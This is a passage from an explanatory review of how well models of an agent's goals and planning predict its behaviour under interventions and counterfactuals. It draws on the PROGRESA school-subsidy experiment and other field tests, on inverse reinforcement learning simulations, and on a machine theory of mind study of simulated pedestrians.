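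*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives another example of what knowing an agent's goals can add to a record of its behaviour. A rat sometimes wants a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, and at other times the yellow cheese and a small pink one. If the rat wants all three, an observer who knows its goals can combine them and plan a good new route, which blending the two recorded routes may not produce.

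This reply supports treating goals as tools for prediction, as Dennett does, but it doesn't show that a system has exactly one true goal. If two goal attributions lead to the same predictions for every possible intervention, no experiment can decide between them. This doesn't affect prediction, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to help the agent or blame it.

### Consequences for each kind of prediction

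A wrong planner model does not damage all predictions equally. For the sophisticated gym customer, the exponential model gives these answers:

| Question | Actual | Exponential model |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: how likely is the customer to buy an ordinary membership? | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Interventional: how likely is a purchase if the gym stops members from skipping? | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Counterfactual: the customer declined on Monday. Would they have bought a membership that day if members could not skip? | 0.63 | 0 |

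Conditional predictions need only a model that fits the agent's recorded behavior, and a wrong model can sometimes fit it perfectly. If it can't, the observer may have to treat systematic mistakes as noise, which makes the predictions vaguer. This happened with the version of Evans and colleagues' model that left out time inconsistency.

A model that fits an agent's behavior perfectly can still make badly wrong predictions about interventions, and more data from the same situation will not reveal the error. This can also happen when the system does not have the supposed objective, as with the program in the grass-sand maze that followed the floor instead of the pill.

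Counterfactual predictions add another source of error, because the observer also uses the planner model to infer the choice noise on the day in question. The answers in the table assume that the Gumbel shocks stay the same under the intervention. The no-skipping rule in fact raises the chance of a purchase from 0.27 to 0.73, so 63 per cent of those who decline an ordinary membership would accept the stricter one (0.46 out of 0.73). The exponential model implies that the rule only makes membership less attractive, so nobody who declined the ordinary membership would have accepted the stricter one.

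An observer who is unsure how the agent plans can assign a probability to each planner model, as with objectives. Suppose the observer thinks the bus manager is equally likely to be a forward-looking planner with the running reward, a planner who considers only the current month, or someone who acts from habit. The predicted chance of replacing a worn engine after the fee is then the average of 0.34, 0.12 and 0.88, which is 0.45. Another year of records without the fee would leave the probabilities of the three models unchanged. But if the manager replaces a worn engine in the first month after learning of the fee, the probability that he acts from habit rises from 0.33 to 0.66.

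## How accurate are the predictions when the intervention is carried out?

To test a prediction about an intervention, researchers can fit a model to behaviour from before the intervention, forecast what will follow, and compare the forecast with what happens. They also need a baseline, since a forecast may be close only because little has changed. The simplest baseline assumes that everyone will keep following their old policy.

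### A school subsidy in Mexico

In 1997 the Mexican government launched PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. To measure its effect, officials chose 320 villages at random to receive payments from autumn 1998 and kept 186 others as a control group. The payments came to about a quarter of the average family's income.

Todd and Wolpin (2003) used this experiment to test a dynamic choice model in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*. They treated each married couple as a planner who decides every year whether to have another child, and whether each child goes to school, works for pay or stays at home. They fitted the model only to families who had not received the subsidy, using data from the control villages in 1997 and 1998 and from the other villages in 1997. They then added the subsidy to the model, recomputed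 the couples' decisions, and compared these with what families in the subsidised villages did in 1998. *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), the final published version, uses the same method.

Nobody had paid these families to send their children to school before, so Todd and Wolpin predicted the subsidy's effect from children's wages. A child who goes to school gives up a wage, so families' responses to wage differences show how many pesos it takes to change their decision. This solves the problem of units that came up with the bus manager. The subsidy also adds a known amount to a payoff, and the effects of such changes are the easiest to identify from past behaviour.

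For children aged 12 to 15, the forecast and actual attendance rates differed by less than one percentage point. The two figures were 74.9 and 74.4 per cent for girls, and 77.1 and 76.3 per cent for boys. The errors were larger in some smaller groups:

| Children | Forecast minus actual, girls (points) | Forecast minus actual, boys (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 12 and 13 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Aged 14 and 15 | −6.0 | +4.4 |
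| Aged 12 to 15, behind in school | +0.9 | +1.3 |
| Aged 12 to 15, behind in school, grade 6 completed | +7.2 | +8.4 |

The model's predictions were least accurate for the children in the last row, who had finished primary school and could go on to the grades with the highest subsidies. But the groups were small, and the experiment did not measure the programme's effect on this last group precisely.

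Forecasting the attendance rate is easier than forecasting how much the subsidy will change it. For girls, the change measured in the experiment was between 7.9 and 10.3 percentage points, depending on the method of calculation. The model's forecast for the subsidised villages was 10.1 points, while a copied policy would have predicted no change. For boys, the model predicted an effect about as large as for girls, but the measured effect was smaller and usually not statistically different from zero, so a copied policy might have predicted it as well as the model did.

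Even the forecast for girls looks slightly better than it was. Todd and Wolpin calculated the predicted effect by subtracting the actual attendance rate without the subsidy from the forecast rate with it. The model's forecasts of attendance without the subsidy tended to be a few points too low, so subtracting those instead would have made the predicted effect a few points larger, and probably too large.

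Todd and Wolpin also forecast the effects of programmes that nobody had tried. They predicted that moving the money for grades 3 to 5 into higher grades would increase the gain in schooling by about a quarter at the same cost. They predicted that paying families 5,000 pesos a year with no conditions would achieve only a fifth of the original gain and cost far more. The experiment used a single payment schedule, so it did not test these forecasts directly.

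Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago fitted a rather different model to data from the same experiment, one that treats the decision about each child separately. Todd and Wolpin (2023) report in *The Best of Both Worlds* that the two models gave similar forecasts for doubling the subsidy. This agreement makes it less likely that the forecast depends on details of either model, although both could share a mistake.

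### Does a good forecast show that people plan?

Phillippe Leite, Ambar Narayan and Emmanuel Skoufias used a much simpler, static model, in which families consider only the current period. It also forecast the results of the Mexican experiment reliably, and it worked for a similar programme in Ecuador. The subsidy rewards attendance soon after it happens, so a family that never looks ahead would still respond.

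A bonus for finishing ninth grade would be a better test, since a family would have to keep a child in school for years before receiving anything. Todd and Wolpin simulated a bonus of 30,000 pesos and predicted that it would raise the share of children finishing ninth grade by about ten percentage points. Families that considered only the current year would respond much less, because the bonus would affect their decisions only in the final year.

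Pension rules provide another test because they give workers reasons to think about later years. In 1982, one firm offered a bonus to workers over 55 who retired. Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise fitted several models to retirements before the offer. Their dynamic model predicted how workers would respond better than a probit model, a standard statistical model of choice that does not represent planning.

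A test on firms had mixed results. *Dynamic Quality Ladder Model Predictions in Nonrandom Holdout Samples* fitted a dynamic model of competing car makers to data from before a change in their environment, and compared its forecasts with those of a vector autoregression, which forecasts several quantities from their past values. For compact cars, the vector autoregression was better in every comparison. For midsize cars and large pickups, the dynamic model tended to forecast better several years ahead. This partly fits Lucas's argument that purely statistical models can forecast well in the short run and still mislead about the effects of a lasting change.

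### Forecasts that failed

Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project offered long-term welfare recipients an earnings supplement for up to three years if they found full-time work within 12 months. Jeremy Lise, Shannon Seitz and Jeffrey Smith fitted a job-search model to the control group in each of two provinces and forecast the rate at which people offered the supplement would move into work. Todd and Wolpin report in their review that the forecast matched the outcome very well in British Columbia but was too high in New Brunswick.

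When Lise and colleagues refitted the model to both groups, the estimates for British Columbia stayed the same and those for New Brunswick changed. The model matched the data only if looking for work was more burdensome in New Brunswick than in British Columbia. The control group's behaviour had not been enough to estimate the New Brunswick model correctly, and the error became clear only when the experiment offered people the supplement.

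Another forecast got the direction of an effect wrong. When PROGRESA expanded to Mexican cities, Manuela Angelucci and Attanasio used a standard demand model to predict how the payments would affect the share of their budgets that households spent on food. Richer households usually spend a smaller share, so the model predicted a fall, but the share rose. This was not a randomised experiment, but two different methods of comparing households with and without the programme both showed the rise.

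The demand model treats a household as a single decision-maker, so it predicts the same spending no matter who receives the money. PROGRESA paid women, and Angelucci and Attanasio suggest that this gave them more say over spending. In households headed by single women, where there was no partner to bargain with, the model's estimates stayed stable after the payments began. The original forecast therefore probably failed because the observer modelled two people with different objectives as one agent.

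Some interventions also introduce a payoff that earlier behaviour could not reveal. Todd and Wolpin give the example of a new welfare programme that some people avoid because they would be ashamed to claim. A control group that has never been able to claim provides no evidence of how strong this shame is. A researcher can estimate it from the people who were offered the programme, but then has to test the model by predicting how the control group behaves instead.

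Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan tested a model's predictions in rural India. In 60 of 120 schools, teachers' pay depended on how many days they attended, which they proved with photographs from a tamper-proof camera. The researchers fitted a dynamic model to these teachers and accurately forecast attendance in the other schools, where pay was flat. However, they had used this control group to choose among several versions of the model, which makes the test less independent.

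A modeller who can see the outcome can keep adjusting a model until it fits. Schorfheide and Wolpin analysed this problem by imagining a policymaker who hires two modellers and rewards them for accuracy. In their numerical example, the policymaker made the best decisions by showing the modellers only half the data, all from the treated group or all from the control group.

### Re-planning and copying in simulated worlds

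In simulations, researchers can try thousands of interventions on an agent whose objective they know. In tests by Villin and colleagues, re-planning did slightly worse than copying when the demonstrations came from one environment, but much better when they came from ten varied environments. Two of their other results show when re-planning loses this advantage.

In one test, all the training environments revealed the same information about the reward, and copying a policy worked about as well as re-planning in those environments. In another test, some training environments were near-duplicates and a few were unusual. Re-planning after observing all ten in turn did barely better in new environments than copying the policy from just one, with worst-case losses of 0.196 and 0.200 respectively. So collecting data from more environments is not enough if most of them test the same parts of the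 reward.

These losses measure how well the observer's policy performs, which is only indirect evidence of whether it matches what the agent would do. econirl's *Counterfactuals*, a page in the documentation for a software package, gives a more direct comparison. The package inferred a reward from simulated behaviour by maximum causal entropy IRL, re-planned after three kinds of change, and compared the result with the policy that the true reward implied. The table gives the total variation between the two policies, on a scale from 0 to 1:

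| Change | Distance from the true policy |
|---|---|
| Different rewards, same transitions | 0.006 |
| Different transitions, same rewards | 0.006 |
| One action removed | 0.004 |

The close match in the second row is surprising because behaviour in one environment is generally not enough to identify an agent's response to new transitions. It is likely only if the observer's extra assumptions about the reward, such as the payoff of a reference action, are true of the simulated agent, which the researcher can ensure in a simulation. The result shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold for real agents.

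### Editing an inferred desire or belief

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* tests whether changing an inferred mental state predicts how an agent's behaviour will change. The agents are simulated pedestrians that move between 24 places in six categories, such as food, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. For each trip, it picks a category, then a place in that category that it believes is open, and walks there by a nearly direct route.

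A neural network was trained on 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians, with their true preferences and beliefs as training targets. In tests, it was given only routes. It estimated a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from earlier trips, then combined these estimates with the current route to predict the destination. Halfway through a trip, it predicted the right destination 36 per cent of the time, for both familiar and new pedestrians. Bayesian inverse planning scored 35 per cent for familiar pedestrians and 40 per cent for new ones, and a method that only counted past visits scored 12 and 15 per cent.

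To test these conditional predictions, the researchers stopped each trip halfway and edited the network's estimate of either the pedestrian's desire or its belief. They made the same change to the simulated pedestrian, which then picked a new destination. The network's top prediction matched the new destination in 6 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of edit and the training data. Its top five predictions included the new destination in 33 to 47 per cent. Random guessing would achieve about 4 and 21 per cent, respectively.

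The network did better than chance but missed most of the changes. When the edit replaces a desire, it specifies the new category, and each category contains only four places, so an observer who knew how the simulator worked could always include the new destination in five guesses. The network's five guesses included it in at most 47 per cent of cases.

A likely reason is that the network still treats the first half of the route as evidence about the destination. It learned from trips in which the pedestrian chose the destination before setting out, so the route and the desire agreed. After the edit, the simulator picks a new destination regardless of where the pedestrian has been walking, so the old route is no longer informative. This is again the difference between seeing and doing, because the network's prediction fits a pedestrian who had the new desire all along and happened to walk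 that way.

Edits to beliefs worked less well. A simulated pedestrian never heads for a place it believes is closed, so marking the original destination as closed should reduce the predicted probability of going there to zero. Instead, the average probability rose very slightly in networks trained on pedestrians with few false beliefs, and fell by about 0.01 in networks trained on pedestrians with more. During ordinary training, pedestrians believed that at most five of the 24 places were closed, so the networks had little opportunity to learn the effect of such a belief. Most false beliefs also made no difference to where a pedestrian was going, whereas desires affected every trip.

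In a further test, the simulator generated a complete new trip after the change, and the unedited network received the first half as input. Its top prediction was the new destination 10 to 18 per cent of the time, and its top five predictions included it 46 to 59 per cent of the time. This test measures how well the network infers a changed goal from new behaviour, which is easier than forecasting the change.

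### What would test a strict counterfactual?

All these tests check interventional predictions rather than strict counterfactuals, which would require repeating a particular occasion with the same noise. Field experiments compare different groups of people, the simulations with changed rewards or transitions compare policies, and the simulated pedestrians pick their new destinations with fresh random numbers.

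A field experiment can measure an average effect very well without showing how the intervention affects each individual. Suppose 65 per cent of children attend school without a subsidy and 74 per cent attend with one. The subsidy may have caused 9 per cent of children to attend and none to stop. Or it may have caused 35 per cent to attend and 26 per cent to stop, for example if families sent one child to school and another to work. A child who would not attend without the subsidy therefore has between a 26 and a 100 per cent chance of attending with it. The second case is extreme, but a subsidy could plausibly cause some children to stop attending. In Todd and Wolpin's simulation, a bonus for finishing ninth grade slightly reduced the share of children who completed sixth grade, which they attribute to families giving some children more schooling and others less.

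Only a simulator that researchers can reset with the same random seed allows a direct test of a strict counterfactual. Déletang and colleagues used this kind of replay to produce counterfactuals for their trained agents. To test an observer's predictions in the same way, a researcher would:

1. Run the agent once and show the observer the recorded behaviour, but not the random numbers.
2. Ask the observer for the probability that the agent would have acted differently after a specified change.
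3. Reset the simulator to the same seed, make the change and run the agent again.
4. Repeat this for many episodes. If the observer is well calibrated, the agent should act differently in about 70 per cent of the cases where the observer gave a probability of 0.7.

Each random number must stay matched to the same event. If a pedestrian takes a detour and the program draws a random number at every step, later events will receive different numbers than they did without the detour, even if the detour should not affect them. Researchers can avoid this by giving each source of noise its own sequence, with one number for each time step.

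The result of a replay also depends on how the programmer used the random numbers. In the pill example, reordering a list changed the counterfactual answer without changing the agent's policy. A successful replay test would therefore show that the observer can predict this particular program, but not that the same model of choice noise is right for a person.

Results from families, mazes and simulated pedestrians are a poor guide to how well inferred goals predict the behaviour of language-model agents, which have far more possible goals and actions. Researchers could test such predictions with the same study designs, by inferring a goal from what an agent does in some settings, predicting its choices in others, and comparing the predictions with a baseline that assumes it will repeat its earlier choices. If they control how the model samples its output, they can also store the random numbers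 and replay an episode with one instruction or fact changed.
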